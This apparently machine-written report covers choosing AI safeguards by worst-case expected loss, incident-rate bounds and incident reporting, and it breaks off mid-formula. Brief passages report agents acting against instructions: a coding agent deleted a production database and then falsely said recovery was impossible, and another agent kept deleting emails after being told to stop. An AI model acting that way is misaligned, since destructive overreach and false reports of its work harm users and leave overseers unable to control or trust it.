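# Choosing AI safeguards by worst-case expected loss when incident data are sparse

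## The choice an operator faces and the terms it needs

Operators of AI systems spend money on safeguards, which are measures that lower the chance or the cost of harm from those systems. Examples include filtering outputs, running monitors, asking people to approve risky steps, and switching a feature off. To choose among safeguards by ordinary cost-benefit analysis, an operator estimates how often harm happens and what it costs, then compares the loss each safeguard would prevent with its price. But an operator that has seen one serious incident, or none, has very little data for estimating how often harm happens.

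Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) is a method from operations research for making decisions when the probabilities are uncertain. The operator considers every probability distribution that is plausible given the evidence, calculates each safeguard's expected (average) loss under the distribution that is worst for that safeguard, and chooses the safeguard with the smallest worst-case expected loss.

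### A firm with one incident

A hypothetical firm runs AI agents on its clients' systems. An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks by taking actions in software. In the first year, an agent caused serious harm, which cost the firm $2 million. An event in which an agent causes serious harm is called an incident. An event in which an agent nearly causes serious harm is called a near miss and does not count as an incident. The firm assumes that any incident would cost $2 million, and it has four options for the coming year.

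Option A is to do nothing more, which is free. Option B is an automated monitor at $0.5 million a year. Option C is human approval of every risky action, at $1.5 million a year. Option D is to suspend the risky feature, which stops the incidents but loses $4 million of business. Each option has a safeguard factor, the fraction of incidents that still happen with the safeguard in place. The firm's best estimate of this factor is 0.5 for the monitor, with a plausible range of 0.3 to 0.8, and 0.2 for human approval, with a plausible range of 0.1 to 0.4.

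The firm also needs a baseline rate, meaning incidents per unit of exposure with no added safeguard. Exposure is the amount of use in which an incident could have happened, and operators may count it in tasks, conversations, miles or years. Here the unit is one year of business at the first year's volume. One incident in one such year gives a baseline rate of one, and the arithmetic is short:

annual cost = price of the safeguard + baseline rate × safeguard factor × $2 million

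| Option | Price ($ million a year) | Safeguard factor (plausible range) | Expected incident cost ($ million) | Expected annual cost ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: nothing more | 0 | 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| B: automated monitor | 0.5 | 0.5 (0.3 to 0.8) | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| C: human approval | 1.5 | 0.2 (0.1 to 0.4) | 0.4 | 1.9 |
| D: suspend the feature | 4.0 | 0 | 0 | 4.0 |

The monitor has the lowest expected loss, $0.4 million below human approval. Expected loss, shown in the last column, is the average of all possible losses, weighted by their probabilities. The loss in any given year can be quite different. Under option A, the firm pays nothing in a year without incidents and $4 million in a year with two, for an average of $2.0 million a year. If incidents arrive independently at an average of one a year, about 8% of years will have three or more, with losses of at least $6 million.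 A firm that could not survive such a year would have to weigh that risk separately, because expected loss counts a dollar lost in a ruinous year the same as any other dollar lost.

### How much one incident can bear

The recommendation to buy the monitor depends on a baseline incident rate that comes from a single event. With the safeguard factors held at their best estimates, doing nothing is cheapest below 0.5 incidents a year. The monitor is cheapest from 0.5 to about 1.7, human approval from there to 6.25, and suspension above 6.25.

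The firm cannot tell from one incident in one year which of these bands it is in. Suppose again that incidents arrive independently at a constant rate. A firm with a true rate of one every four years, which should buy nothing, would still see exactly one incident in its first year about 19% of the time. The figure is about 37% for a firm with a true rate of one a year, and about 15% for a firm with a true rate of three a year, which should pay for human approval. Seeing exactly one incident is therefore only about twice as likely at the middle rate as at either of the others.

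Even that may overstate the evidence, because incidents may not arrive independently. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) compares two kinds of model fitted to logs of coding agents. In one, each error temporarily raises the rate of further errors, and in the other, past errors have no effect. The first kind better predicted the timing and type of 52 errors in 78 held-out sessions. The authors call the analysis exploratory, and their "incidents" are events such as a failed file read, which are far less serious than a $2 million loss. But if serious incidents also cluster, one bad year is weaker evidence about the long-run rate than the simple calculation suggests.

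The safeguard factor is no more certain. Even if the baseline rate is exactly one, the monitor's annual cost ranges from $1.1 million, if it lets 30% of incidents through, to $2.1 million, if it lets 80% through. At 80%, the firm would have done better to buy nothing. The annual cost of human approval ranges from $1.7 million to $2.3 million.

Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, write expected loss as the probability that a system fails, times the probability that the failure causes harm at the chosen level of automation, times the average severity of the harm. This decomposition is useful, but their example treats a single loss as the average loss over many releases. The example is Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012 after a faulty software release. They set that loss equal to the failure probability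 times 0.9 (the chance that a failure does harm) times an assumed maximum exposure of $500 million, and solve for a failure probability of about 0.98 per release. A release process that fails 2% of the time could also have produced that loss, so one disaster is not enough to distinguish a 2% failure probability from a 98% one.

### Chance and ambiguity

The firm in the example faces two kinds of uncertainty. The first is chance under a known distribution. Even if the firm knew that its baseline rate was one incident a year, it could not predict next year's number, because 37% of years would have no incidents, 37% would have one, and 26% would have two or more. The second is ambiguity, which is uncertainty about the right distribution. The firm is unsure whether the rate is a quarter, one or three incidents a year.

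Economists trace the distinction to Frank Knight and John Maynard Keynes, who both wrote about it in 1921. *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (2024) illustrates it with three cases a regulator might face. In the first, an agency can put the risk of death from an activity at 1 in 100,000. In the second, it can only give a range, such as 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 40,000. In the third, in a phrase the article borrows, "we simply do not know". The firm is in the second case. It can't give a single rate, but its first year would be hard to reconcile with a rate of one incident a century or fifty a year.

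Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 thought experiment shows why ambiguity needs its own treatment. One urn holds 50 red and 50 blue balls, and a second holds red and blue balls in unknown proportion. Many people prefer to draw from the first urn when offered a prize for drawing red, and still prefer it when the same prize is for drawing blue. No single probability for the second urn fits both choices, because the first choice implies that red has less than an even chance there and the second implies the same of blue, but the two chances must add up to one. The pattern makes sense if people hold several probabilities in mind and judge each bet by the least favourable.

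In *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, a survey of the field, Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024) cite evidence of this ambiguity aversion from financial markets, insurance, brain imaging and rhesus macaques, and present it as support for the worst-case criterion. The evidence supports the claim that people and monkeys behave this way, but experiments on behaviour cannot settle whether a firm should spend its safety budget this way.

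### The worst-case rule

DRO turns the several-probabilities idea into a procedure. The ambiguity set, written 𝒫, holds all the distributions that the decision-maker treats as plausible given the evidence. Let x be the option, Z whatever chance decides (here, the number of incidents in the coming year), and ℓ(x, Z) the resulting loss. The firm then solves

minimise over x: the maximum over P in 𝒫 of E_P[ℓ(x, Z)]

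where E_P is the average under distribution P. The calculation runs from the inside out. For each option, find the distribution in the set that makes its expected loss largest, then pick the option for which this largest figure is smallest. This is the worst-case rule, and economists call it maxmin expected utility. Kuhn and colleagues call the inner step "nature's subproblem", as if an opponent chose the distribution after seeing the operator's move.

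A set of two baseline rates, one incident every four years and two a year, is enough to show how the rule works when each safeguard factor is kept at its best estimate. The larger of the two expected costs is $4.0 million for option A, $2.5 million for B, $2.3 million for C and $4.0 million for D. The rule therefore picks human approval, although the monitor was cheapest at one incident a year. These rates are only illustrative, and a set that the evidence supports would also have to allow for the plausible range of each safeguard factor. In such a set too, options A, B and C all do worst at the highest rate, so the choice depends on the upper limit, and a carelessly chosen limit can determine the result.

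DRO falls between two older approaches. If the ambiguity set holds one distribution, the formula reduces to ordinary expected loss, as in the table. Robust optimization drops probabilities and guards against the worst outcome. It would be useless to the firm because the number of incidents in a year has no definite upper limit. Only suspension has a finite worst case, so the method would always lead to suspension, whatever the incident record. DRO is less severe because it still averages over outcomes under each distribution and takes the worst case only over distributions. How much less severe depends entirely on how wide the set is.

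The statistician Abraham Wald studied the maximin criterion, which judges each action by its worst possible outcome, and *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites his 1950 book for it. In 1958 Herbert Scarf applied worst-case thinking to distributions in the newsvendor problem, where a seller must order stock before knowing demand. Scarf's seller knows only the mean and variance of demand, and orders the amount that does best under the least favourable distribution with that mean and variance. In 1989 Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler derived the rule of choosing by worst-case expected loss from axioms about preference. According to Kuhn and colleagues, early distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) mostly used sets of distributions defined by means, variances and similar summaries. Quite different distributions can share the same summaries, so these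 sets included some very implausible ones. From 2013 Aharon Ben-Tal and others built sets from data instead. They start from a nominal distribution, the single best estimate, which is usually the distribution observed in past records, and include every distribution within a chosen radius of it. With more data the radius can shrink, until DRO becomes ordinary expected-loss minimisation. The firm has only one incident on record, so its nominal distribution would be poorly supported and it has no good reason yet to choose a small radius.

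### Preventing incidents and limiting damage

Options B, C and D all make incidents rarer. Other safeguards reduce the loss from each incident without changing how many occur. Yan and colleagues describe a case from July 2025 in which a coding agent on the Replit platform deleted a production database despite repeated instructions restricting changes, then wrongly reported that recovery was impossible. Prevention would have meant denying the agent access to the database, and damage limitation would have meant having a backup that staff could restore quickly.

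The two kinds of safeguard can have the same expected cost under the firm's point estimate. For example, a rollback system that costs $0.5 million a year and cuts the cost of each incident from $2 million to $1 million has an expected annual cost of $1.5 million, the same as the monitor's. In the DRO formula, the rollback system changes only the loss ℓ, while the monitor changes the distribution of incidents. The set of plausible distributions therefore depends on whether the firm buys the monitor, which makes it a decision-dependent ambiguity set and complicates the mathematics. The monitor also makes later incident data harder to interpret, because incidents counted while it runs reflect the baseline rate multiplied by the safeguard factor. Incidents counted with a rollback system still show the baseline rate directly.

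Some harm cannot be reversed. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, adapt the way banks break down credit losses and multiply the probability of a harmful action by its severity and its "blast radius", or reach. They then prove that no amount of detection or reversal can replace prevention against irreversible harm. The proof relies on an axiom that review cannot intercept the irreversible action, which nearly assumes the conclusion. A firm whose staff approve each deletion before it runs would reject that axiom. Even without it, spending on reversal does not reduce harm that cannot be reversed.

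Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, use "risk mitigation" for measures that reduce either the likelihood or the severity of harm, which excludes accepting a risk or transferring it to someone else. *Dark Speculation* (2025) defines mitigation more narrowly, as an alternative course of events that stops the pivotal event and so lowers the expected loss. This report uses "safeguard" in the broader sense, which excludes insurance because insurance moves the cost of an incident without reducing the harm. The line between prevention and limitation is not always sharp, since a monitor can prevent an incident by halting an agent before it acts or limit the damage by halting it partway through. The example simplifies this by putting the monitor's whole effect into the safeguard factor.

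### Where the method comes from

No published study appears to use distributionally robust optimization (DRO) to choose which safeguard a firm should pay for when incident data are sparse. In the closest work, some models set spending using a known probability, and others take a worst case over something other than the probability.

The best-known spending model comes from cybersecurity. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) explains that Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb assumed in 2002 that each extra dollar of protection lowers the chance of a breach by less than the dollar before. For the two families of curves they studied, the best budget never exceeds about 37% of the expected loss without the investment. That ceiling applies to spending that a firm can adjust smoothly, so it is only a rough guide to choosing among four fixed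 options. It also depends on the incident rate, which the firm does not know. At one incident a year, the ceiling is about $0.74 million, which is enough for the monitor but well short of the cost of human approval. At three a year, it is about $2.2 million, which is enough for human approval.

Among worst-case approaches, *SAGE* (Eslamimehr, 2026) is mathematically closest to the choice considered here. It describes a system that decides how to handle each request to a generative model, with actions ranging from a normal answer through refusal to an incident process. The system uses an ambiguity set for how dangerous the request is, rules out any action whose worst-case expected catastrophic loss exceeds a ceiling, and picks among the rest by secondary costs such as needless refusals. It thus applies worst-case expected loss to AI safeguards, but only one request at a time and with the safeguards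 already in place. Nagaraj and Lee bring ambiguity into the choice of containment measures and propose "robust containment sizing" as a counterpart to how a bank sets its capital. Their numbers are illustrative, and the central open problem they leave is calibration to deployment data.

Other authors apply worst-case analysis to related decisions. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) show that a regulator gets the best guarantee across all the ways a firm might learn and all the preferences it might have by capping how fast the firm may scale up a risky technology. *Friend or Foe* (2025) examines whether to rely on an AI whose alignment is unknown. As the decision-maker gives more weight to the worst case, the best policy shifts from full trust to partial hedges and then to ignoring the AI.

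The method for the firm's problem therefore draws on three fields. Operations research supplies the formula and the means of solving it. Reliability engineers, who study how often equipment fails, have long estimated rates from very few failures, although Ziosi and colleagues find that the application of reliability engineering to the most capable general-purpose AI systems remains limited. Decision theory addresses whether a firm ought to follow the worst-case rule at all.

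## Assembling the incident record

The firm's baseline rate of one incident a year comes from a record with a single entry. Before an operator does any statistics with such a record, it has to know what an entry means. The number of incidents in any record depends on three things:

recorded incidents = exposure × harm rate × chance of detection and reporting

The harm rate is the number of incidents per unit of exposure, whether or not anyone notices them. With no added safeguard, it equals the baseline rate. The equation holds on average, since the count varies by chance from year to year. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) applies the same reasoning to public data. A rising count may mean that AI systems have become more harmful, that people use them more, or that people report more of the harm.

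The firm's estimate assumes that the last factor, the chance of detection, is 100%. If the firm detects only half of its incidents, one recorded incident points to a baseline rate of two a year. The monitor is the cheapest option only up to about 1.7 incidents a year. Assuming that missed incidents also cost $2 million each, the recommendation therefore switches to human approval once the chance of detection falls below 60%. A loss of that size is hard to overlook, but the firm may not learn that its agent caused it. For example, an agent could corrupt a client's records in March, and the client could find the damage in October and blame its own staff.

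Mengesha and colleagues describe six stages between a harm and an entry in a public database. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise that an AI system caused it, keep a record, and pass that record to someone who reports it. The database then has to pick up the report and accept it as within scope. If 80% of incidents passed each stage, only about 26% would reach the database. The first three stages also apply to a private record, and at the same rate they would leave about half. Real figures can be far lower. For consumer fraud, Mengesha and colleagues cite surveys from 2005 to 2017 in which about 4.8% of victims complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau.

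### What counts as an incident

Most of the numbers that people quote about AI incidents come from two public collections. The AI Incident Database takes reports from contributors, mostly news articles, and human editors review them. The *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), uses language models to sort news stories. The EU AI Act defines a "serious incident", and California's SB 53, a 2025 law on developers of the most capable ("frontier") models, defines a "critical safety incident". *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares these definitions and finds that they differ most on events that could have caused harm but did not.

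| Definition | What counts | Events without harm |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment that involves an AI system | Included |
| OECD | Harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment that an AI system directly or indirectly causes | Listed separately as "hazards" |
| EU AI Act | Death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breach of duties that protect fundamental rights, serious harm to property or the environment | Excluded |
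| California's SB 53 | Death or injury from a breach of a model's weights or from loss of control of a model, harm from a catastrophic risk, or a model deceiving its developer to get round controls | Included only for deception that materially raises catastrophic risk |

The firm's $2 million loss would fit the first two definitions. It might fit the third, depending on how a regulator reads "serious harm to property". It would not fit the fourth, because nobody died or was injured and the loss was far from catastrophic.

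Including events without harm can greatly increase a total. When Mengesha and colleagues were writing, the OECD's monitor held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards, so adding the hazards raised the count by 58%. But the monitor's definition of a hazard is much broader than a near miss. Recent entries include Microsoft's lobbying against a ban on Chinese data-centre parts and a forecast that AI will cost Germany 800,000 jobs over 15 years, and in neither case did a system nearly do serious harm.

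Counting near misses as incidents would greatly overstate the firm's expected losses. Suppose its agents also had seven near misses in the first year. The AI Incident Database's definition includes near misses, so the count would be eight. At a baseline rate of eight a year, suspending the feature would appear to be the cheapest option. This result is wrong because the cost formula assumes a $2 million loss for every event counted, and the near misses did not cost that much.

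Near misses are still useful data, though they are better evidence of changes in the incident rate than of the rate itself. To estimate the rate from them, the firm would need to know what fraction of such events end in serious harm, and it cannot learn that from one incident. But if near misses per unit of exposure double while staff report them as diligently as before, the incident rate has probably risen too. A campaign to encourage reporting will also raise the count, even if the incident rate stays the same. Sidhu and colleagues note that mature high-risk industries include near misses in their formal surveillance, and that AI has no widely adopted equivalent.

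The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* summarises a December 2025 meeting of 36 experts that dealt with the same tension. Definitions that leave out near misses lose early warnings, but overly broad ones produce noise. The recommendation was to require reports of severe incidents and give near misses a voluntary channel. An operator can similarly keep two lists, one for severe incidents and one for near misses.

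Some events are hard to put on either list. In November 2026 the OECD's monitor classed it as an incident when Anthropic's Claude deleted a law professor's lecture notes and syllabus, although he later got the files back. A firm that counts only serious losses might call that a near miss. Sidhu and colleagues leave open whether a recurring fault is one incident or many. The AI Incident Database has a single entry for reports that Discord wrongly banned more than 8,000 users. If one faulty update harms three of the firm's clients on the same day, the firm could record three incidents at $2 million each or one at $6 million. Recording one at $2 million would understate the loss. If the firm records three, it could not treat them as independent events when estimating a rate.

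### Large databases, few relevant cases

The public databases are large and growing. In mid-November 2026, the latest entry in the AI Incident Database was number 1828 (entry numbers are only a rough guide to the count), and the OECD's monitor held about 18,935 incidents and hazards. Much of the difference comes from how the two collect data. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the monitor draws on a service that processes more than 150,000 news articles a day. It groups articles about the same event within a four-day window, so a story that returns to the news a month later can appear as a second event. The tracker in MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) uses language models to reclassify reports from the AI Incident Database, so it is not an independent count.

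These totals fall sharply when an operator counts only its own kind of harm. *AI Incident Roundup*, by the database's editor (Atherton, 2026), sorts the 148 entries added from May to July 2026 by theme. Scams and impersonation account for 27 and political influence operations for 25. Only 11 concern AI agents, cybersecurity and operational misuse, and several of those describe criminals using AI as a tool. The closest match to the firm's problem may be an incident in which an agent called OpenClaw reportedly tried to delete a Meta AI researcher's emails despite her commands to stop. The firm could not calculate an incident rate even from a perfect match, because no public source reports how many tasks such agents carried out over the same period.

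Trends in the raw totals are no easier to interpret. In TIME, Booth (2026) cites the AI Incident Database as showing that reported incidents rose 50% a year from 2022 to 2024. The OECD says incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. Both can be true, but neither measures the rate of harm. Atherton warns readers against treating clusters of entries as measures of frequency. The summer batch, for example, contains many entries from Kosovo because he noticed reports about the election there and worked backwards through the local press.

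### Estimating a rate from public sources

Mengesha and colleagues propose a way to get more out of these sources. The analyst begins with a precisely worded question that specifies the subject at risk, the opportunity for harm, the risk event to count and the timeframe (SORT). The firm could ask, "Among tasks that our agents carry out on clients' systems with permission to change data, how many cause serious harm in a year?" The analyst thus settles the definition and the unit of exposure before counting.

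The analyst then estimates total harm and total exposure for two periods, using the best evidence available. Tier 1 is direct measurement by an authoritative source, such as mandatory crash reports. Tier 2 is an estimate from several partial sources, with incident databases giving a lower bound on harm. Tier 3 is a plausible range given by experts. If the top of that range is more than 100 times the bottom, or the experts cannot agree, the estimate falls into tier 4 and the analyst abstains.

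If the analyst does not abstain, the trends in exposure and in harm per unit of exposure give one of four classes. When exposure is growing, the class is "escalating" if harm per unit is also growing and "mitigating" if it is falling. When exposure is shrinking, the class is "concentrating" if harm per unit is growing and "receding" if it is falling. When a trend's direction is unclear, the result is "unclassifiable".

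The main case study covers conversations in 2024 and 2025 in which US users seek support for suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The risk event is a chatbot encouraging such thoughts or failing to discourage them. A language model searched the AI Incident Database and found two full matches in 2024 and twelve in 2025. The model estimated that there were two harmful conversations in 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025.

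Almost all of that jump comes from two composite stories about many users. Of the twelve matches, six describe individual people, three describe safety tests and three are composites. One of the two composites behind the jump reports an OpenAI statement on how many users show signs of suicidal thinking. That figure appears to measure exposure, since it doesn't cover how the chatbot replied, so it is doubtful even as a lower bound on harm. The OECD's monitor produced 8 matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025, but removing duplicates and composites left one individual case in 2024 and three in 2025. The published procedure is to report no database trend when either year has fewer than three full matches, and 2024 had two. The paper nevertheless treats the database figures as consistent with an upward trend.

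For a better estimate, they turned to usage data. From ChatGPT's user numbers, its share of chatbot traffic and the US share of its users, they estimated that weekly US users of all chatbots grew from about 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025. OpenAI had reported that about 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Applying that share to all chatbots gave about 4 million relevant conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. They then used OpenAI's tests of its own models to estimate the share of undesired replies, which was about 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. This gave an estimate of 2.4 million harmful conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

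The amount of harm rose by two-thirds, while the rate fell from 60% of relevant conversations to 33%. The framework classifies this trend as mitigating. To allow for error, it gives each estimate X an uncertainty factor u and assumes a 95% chance that the true value lies between X/u and uX. With u set at 2 for harm and 1.5 for exposure, these inputs alone give a probability of about 82% that exposure rose and the rate fell. The framework then moves some of that probability to "unclassifiable", because the direction of the rate's change is uncertain, and reports 58.6% for mitigating, 31.6% for unclassifiable and 9.8% for escalating.

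The biggest weakness, which these percentages do not cover, is that the harm estimate applies one company's tests of its own models to every chatbot, including companion apps popular with teenagers. The harm estimate is the exposure estimate multiplied by the share of undesired replies, so the entire fall in the rate comes from those tests.

Better reporting makes the exercise much more convincing. US regulators require companies to report certain crashes of automated vehicles. The paper's count of these crashes rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025, but its estimate of miles driven rose from 57 million to 187 million, so the crash rate fell from about 9.4 to 5.4 per million miles. The weight on "mitigating" was 91%, although the mileage was partly extrapolated from an industry group's totals and the milestones of one operator, Waymo.

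A monitoring body can sensibly abstain, but the firm can't, because declining to choose amounts to option A. Suppose the firm knew only that its baseline rate was between 0.1 and 10 incidents a year, a range of two orders of magnitude. Each of its four options is cheapest somewhere in that range. With the safeguard factors at their best estimates, the worst-case costs are $20 million for doing nothing, $10.5 million for the monitor, $5.5 million for human approval and $4 million for suspension. Under the worst-case rule, the firm would suspend the feature. It could therefore lose $4 million of business because its incident record is too poor to rule out ten incidents a year.

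### What operators must report, and to whom

Current laws on mandatory incident reporting will do little to fill the gaps for a firm like this one. Once the EU AI Act's high-risk rules apply, providers and deployers of high-risk systems will have to report serious incidents to national authorities. The deadline is two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and 15 days for other cases. Providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk must report to the EU AI Office, but companies that only deploy those models have no such duty. Mengesha and colleagues point out that nobody has a mandate to combine these reports or share them with the public.

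SB 53 gives the handful of frontier developers it covers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury, developers must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and will require frontier developers to report the same kinds of event to the state. An earlier version of the act set a much higher threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. Neither law requires the reports to be made public.

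Mengesha and colleagues found no other jurisdiction with AI-specific incident reporting as of May 2026, but Australia may introduce it. According to a November 2026 entry in the OECD's monitor, its prime minister has announced a regulator that will require rapid incident reporting, after an OpenAI agent breached a health department website.

A firm that runs agents for business clients is not a frontier developer, and its system may not be high-risk under EU law. It and similar firms could each lose $2 million without having to tell any regulator. Participants in The Future Society's meeting observed that disclosing such a loss voluntarily would invite lawsuits and damage a firm's reputation. They recommended trusted intermediaries that collect reports from many companies and pass them on anonymously, as already happens in cybersecurity. Pooling reports this way would help a great deal with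 rare events if each company also shared its exposure. Without such pooling, the firm must rely mainly on its own record.

### Incidents that automated monitors miss

A firm that relies on automated monitoring alone will have an incomplete incident record. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) analysed hundreds of thousands of incidents at Microsoft from June 2020 to February 2024. People such as engineers and customers reported 38.3% of the incidents in generative AI services, compared with 13.7% in other cloud services. Chen, Yan and colleagues suggest that the share was higher because nearly half of the generative AI services were still in development or preview, and because many of their monitors were adapted from tools for other kinds of service.

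Most of these incidents were service failures rather than harm to anyone. Among the severe ones, 49.8% were degraded performance, 35.7% were failed deployments and 14.5% were invalid outputs from the model. The invalid outputs are the most relevant to a firm worried about what its agents do. Users often find them first, because a monitor that easily detects an unresponsive server may be unable to detect that a fluent answer is wrong.

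If the firm counted only incidents that automated monitors flagged, and the Microsoft proportion held, it would record about 62% of its incidents. One recorded incident would then suggest a baseline rate of about 1.6 a year, just below the point where human approval becomes cheaper than the monitor. Coverage could be even lower, because the study includes only incidents that a person or system reported. False alarms inflate the count. They made up 11.0% of incidents in generative AI services and 3.8% elsewhere, so someone has to confirm each alert before it enters the record. A new monitor also raises the chance of detection, so recorded incidents may rise in the year after the firm buys one.

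### A checklist for a usable record

An operator should record every month of use, including months without incidents, because those months are evidence too. It should also split the record whenever the system changes. In the self-harm study, the estimated share of undesired replies fell from 60% to 8% within a few months as OpenAI updated its models, so an average over that period would not describe any one version. Sidhu and colleagues recommend keeping logs of users' interactions, agents' actions and changes in permissions, although logging user data raises privacy concerns.

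| Item | What to write down | In the firm's case |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | The harm that counts, how large it must be, and how to count repeated failures from one cause | Serious harm by an agent, at about $2 million per incident |
| Exposure | The amount of use in which the harm could have happened | One unit is a year at first-year volume, so a year at double the volume is two units |
| System version | The model, its instructions, tools and permissions, and the date of every change | A new model starts a new block of exposure |
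| Safeguards in force | Which safeguards ran, on which tasks and on which dates | No added safeguard in the first year, so the count bears directly on the baseline rate |
| Detection method | Who or what found the event, when it happened and when they found it | A monitor's alert, a staff report or a client's complaint |
| Near misses | A separate list of events that nearly caused serious harm, with whatever stopped each one | A deletion that a staff member happened to notice in time |

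## Bounding an incident rate from few or no incidents

The firm's single incident is compatible with baseline rates well above and well below one a year. If, as before, incidents arrive independently at a constant rate, their count follows a Poisson distribution, and we can calculate the limits of that range from the count and the exposure. With a rate of λ per unit of exposure and t units of exposure, the chance of no incidents is e^(−λt) and the chance of exactly one is λt × e^(−λt).

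### Limits from a count of zero or one

For an operator that has seen no incidents, the 95% upper limit is the rate at which a clean record would have had only a 5% chance:

e^(−λt) = 0.05, so λ = 3.0 ÷ t

No incidents in one year gives an upper limit of three a year, and no incidents in ten years gives 0.3 a year. The firm has seen one incident, so its upper limit is the rate that would give a 5% chance of seeing one or none, and its lower limit is the rate that would give a 5% chance of seeing one or more.

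Upper limit: e^(−λ) × (1 + λ) = 0.05, so λ = 4.74

Lower limit: 1 − e^(−λ) = 0.05, so λ = 0.05

The firm's baseline rate therefore lies between 0.05 and 4.74 incidents a year, or between one every 20 years and one every 11 weeks. The range narrows slowly as incidents accumulate.

| Incidents in one unit of exposure | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3.00 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 4.74 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 6.30 |
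| 3 | 0.82 | 7.75 |
| 10 | 5.43 | 16.96 |

Each limit has its own 5% chance of error, so the two together form a 90% interval. The 95% level is a convention, but it affects whether suspending the feature could be the cheapest option. With the safeguard factors at their best estimates, suspension is cheapest only above 6.25 incidents a year, which is outside the firm's range. A 99% upper limit would be 6.64, so the range would then include rates at which suspension is cheapest. Imperfect detection also widens the range. If the firm notices only half of its incidents, both limits double, to about 0.1 and 9.5.

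*The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) gives the correct reading of a 95% upper limit for software tests: if the software were worse than the claimed limit, it would have at most a 5% chance of passing them all. So the upper limit of 4.74 does not mean there is a 95% chance that the true rate is below it. That chance also depends on how likely a high rate was before the data were seen. Suppose that 90% of the systems that take a software test have exactly the failure rate it is meant to exclude, and the other 10% never fail. Of every 1,000 systems, 45 bad ones and 100 good ones would pass, so 31% of those that passed would be bad.

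### Demonstrating a rate below one in a million

If each of n tasks independently has a probability p of causing an incident, the binomial probability of no incidents is (1 − p)^n. With p at one in a million, this falls to 5% when n is about three million, so an agent must complete about three million tasks without an incident to show with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher than one in a million. The Poisson distribution gives almost the same limit for rare events. An agent that handles 10,000 tasks a week would need nearly six years to complete three million. A single incident in that time would raise the requirement to about 4.74 million tasks.

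A safe system can also fail this test. If its true rate is one in ten million, a tenth of the target, it has a 26% chance of at least one incident in three million tasks. It would need a true rate of about one in 58 million to pass 95% of the time.

### How the estimate depends on the prior

Bayesian inference gives the probability of each possible rate. The analyst starts with a prior, a probability distribution that describes beliefs about the rate before seeing the record. They then multiply the prior by the chance of the record at each rate and rescale the result to total one, which gives the posterior distribution. The chance of the firm's record at rate λ is λ × e^(−λ).

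A flat prior weights every rate equally and gives a posterior mean of 2 incidents a year. The Jeffreys prior, a common default, weights rates in proportion to 1/√λ, which favours low rates, and gives a posterior mean of 1.5. In general, the flat prior adds one to the count before dividing by exposure, and the Jeffreys prior adds a half. Human approval becomes cheaper than the monitor at 1.7 incidents a year, which lies between the two means.

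A flat prior gives a rate between 100 and 101 incidents a year as much weight as a rate between zero and one, so it is less neutral than it may sound. An alternative is to give equal weight to each tenfold range of rates. With 20 incidents in 20 years, that prior gives a posterior mean of 1 incident a year, compared with 1.05 for the flat prior and 1.025 for the Jeffreys prior, so the choice hardly matters. With no incidents, the flat prior's estimate is twice the Jeffreys estimate, regardless of how many years of data there are.

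The same problem arises with tests. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) estimates a failure probability with a flat prior between 0 and 1, which gives

(failures + 1) ÷ (trials + 2)

The estimate is one half before any trials and gradually moves away from that as data come in. In one of the framework's examples, a traffic situation is so rare that testers re-enact it 1,000 times on a track. If every trial went well, the formula would give a failure probability of about 0.001, while a Jeffreys prior would give about 0.0005.

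Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, object that a complete prior usually specifies more than anyone knows. An assessor may have grounds for saying that a failure rate is probably below some figure, but rarely for assigning a weight to every possible rate. The extra detail does little harm when there are plenty of failures, but it can determine the result when there are few or none.

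### Conservative Bayesian inference

Peter Bishop and colleagues introduced conservative Bayesian inference in 2011 to avoid inventing that extra detail. It has four steps:

1. The assessor states only the part of a prior that the evidence supports, such as "I am 90% confident that this failure is impossible."
2. The analyst considers every complete prior consistent with the statement. There are infinitely many, because the remaining 10% could lie at any failure probability above zero.
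3. The analyst updates each of these priors on the test results.
4. The analyst reports the worst answer that any of them gives.

The set of priors plays the same part here as the ambiguity set does in DRO.

Take the 90% statement and 1,000 trials without a failure. Suppose that the remaining 10% all lies at a single failure probability, q. After the trials, the expected failure probability is

0.1 × q × (1 − q)^1000 ÷ [0.9 + 0.1 × (1 − q)^1000]

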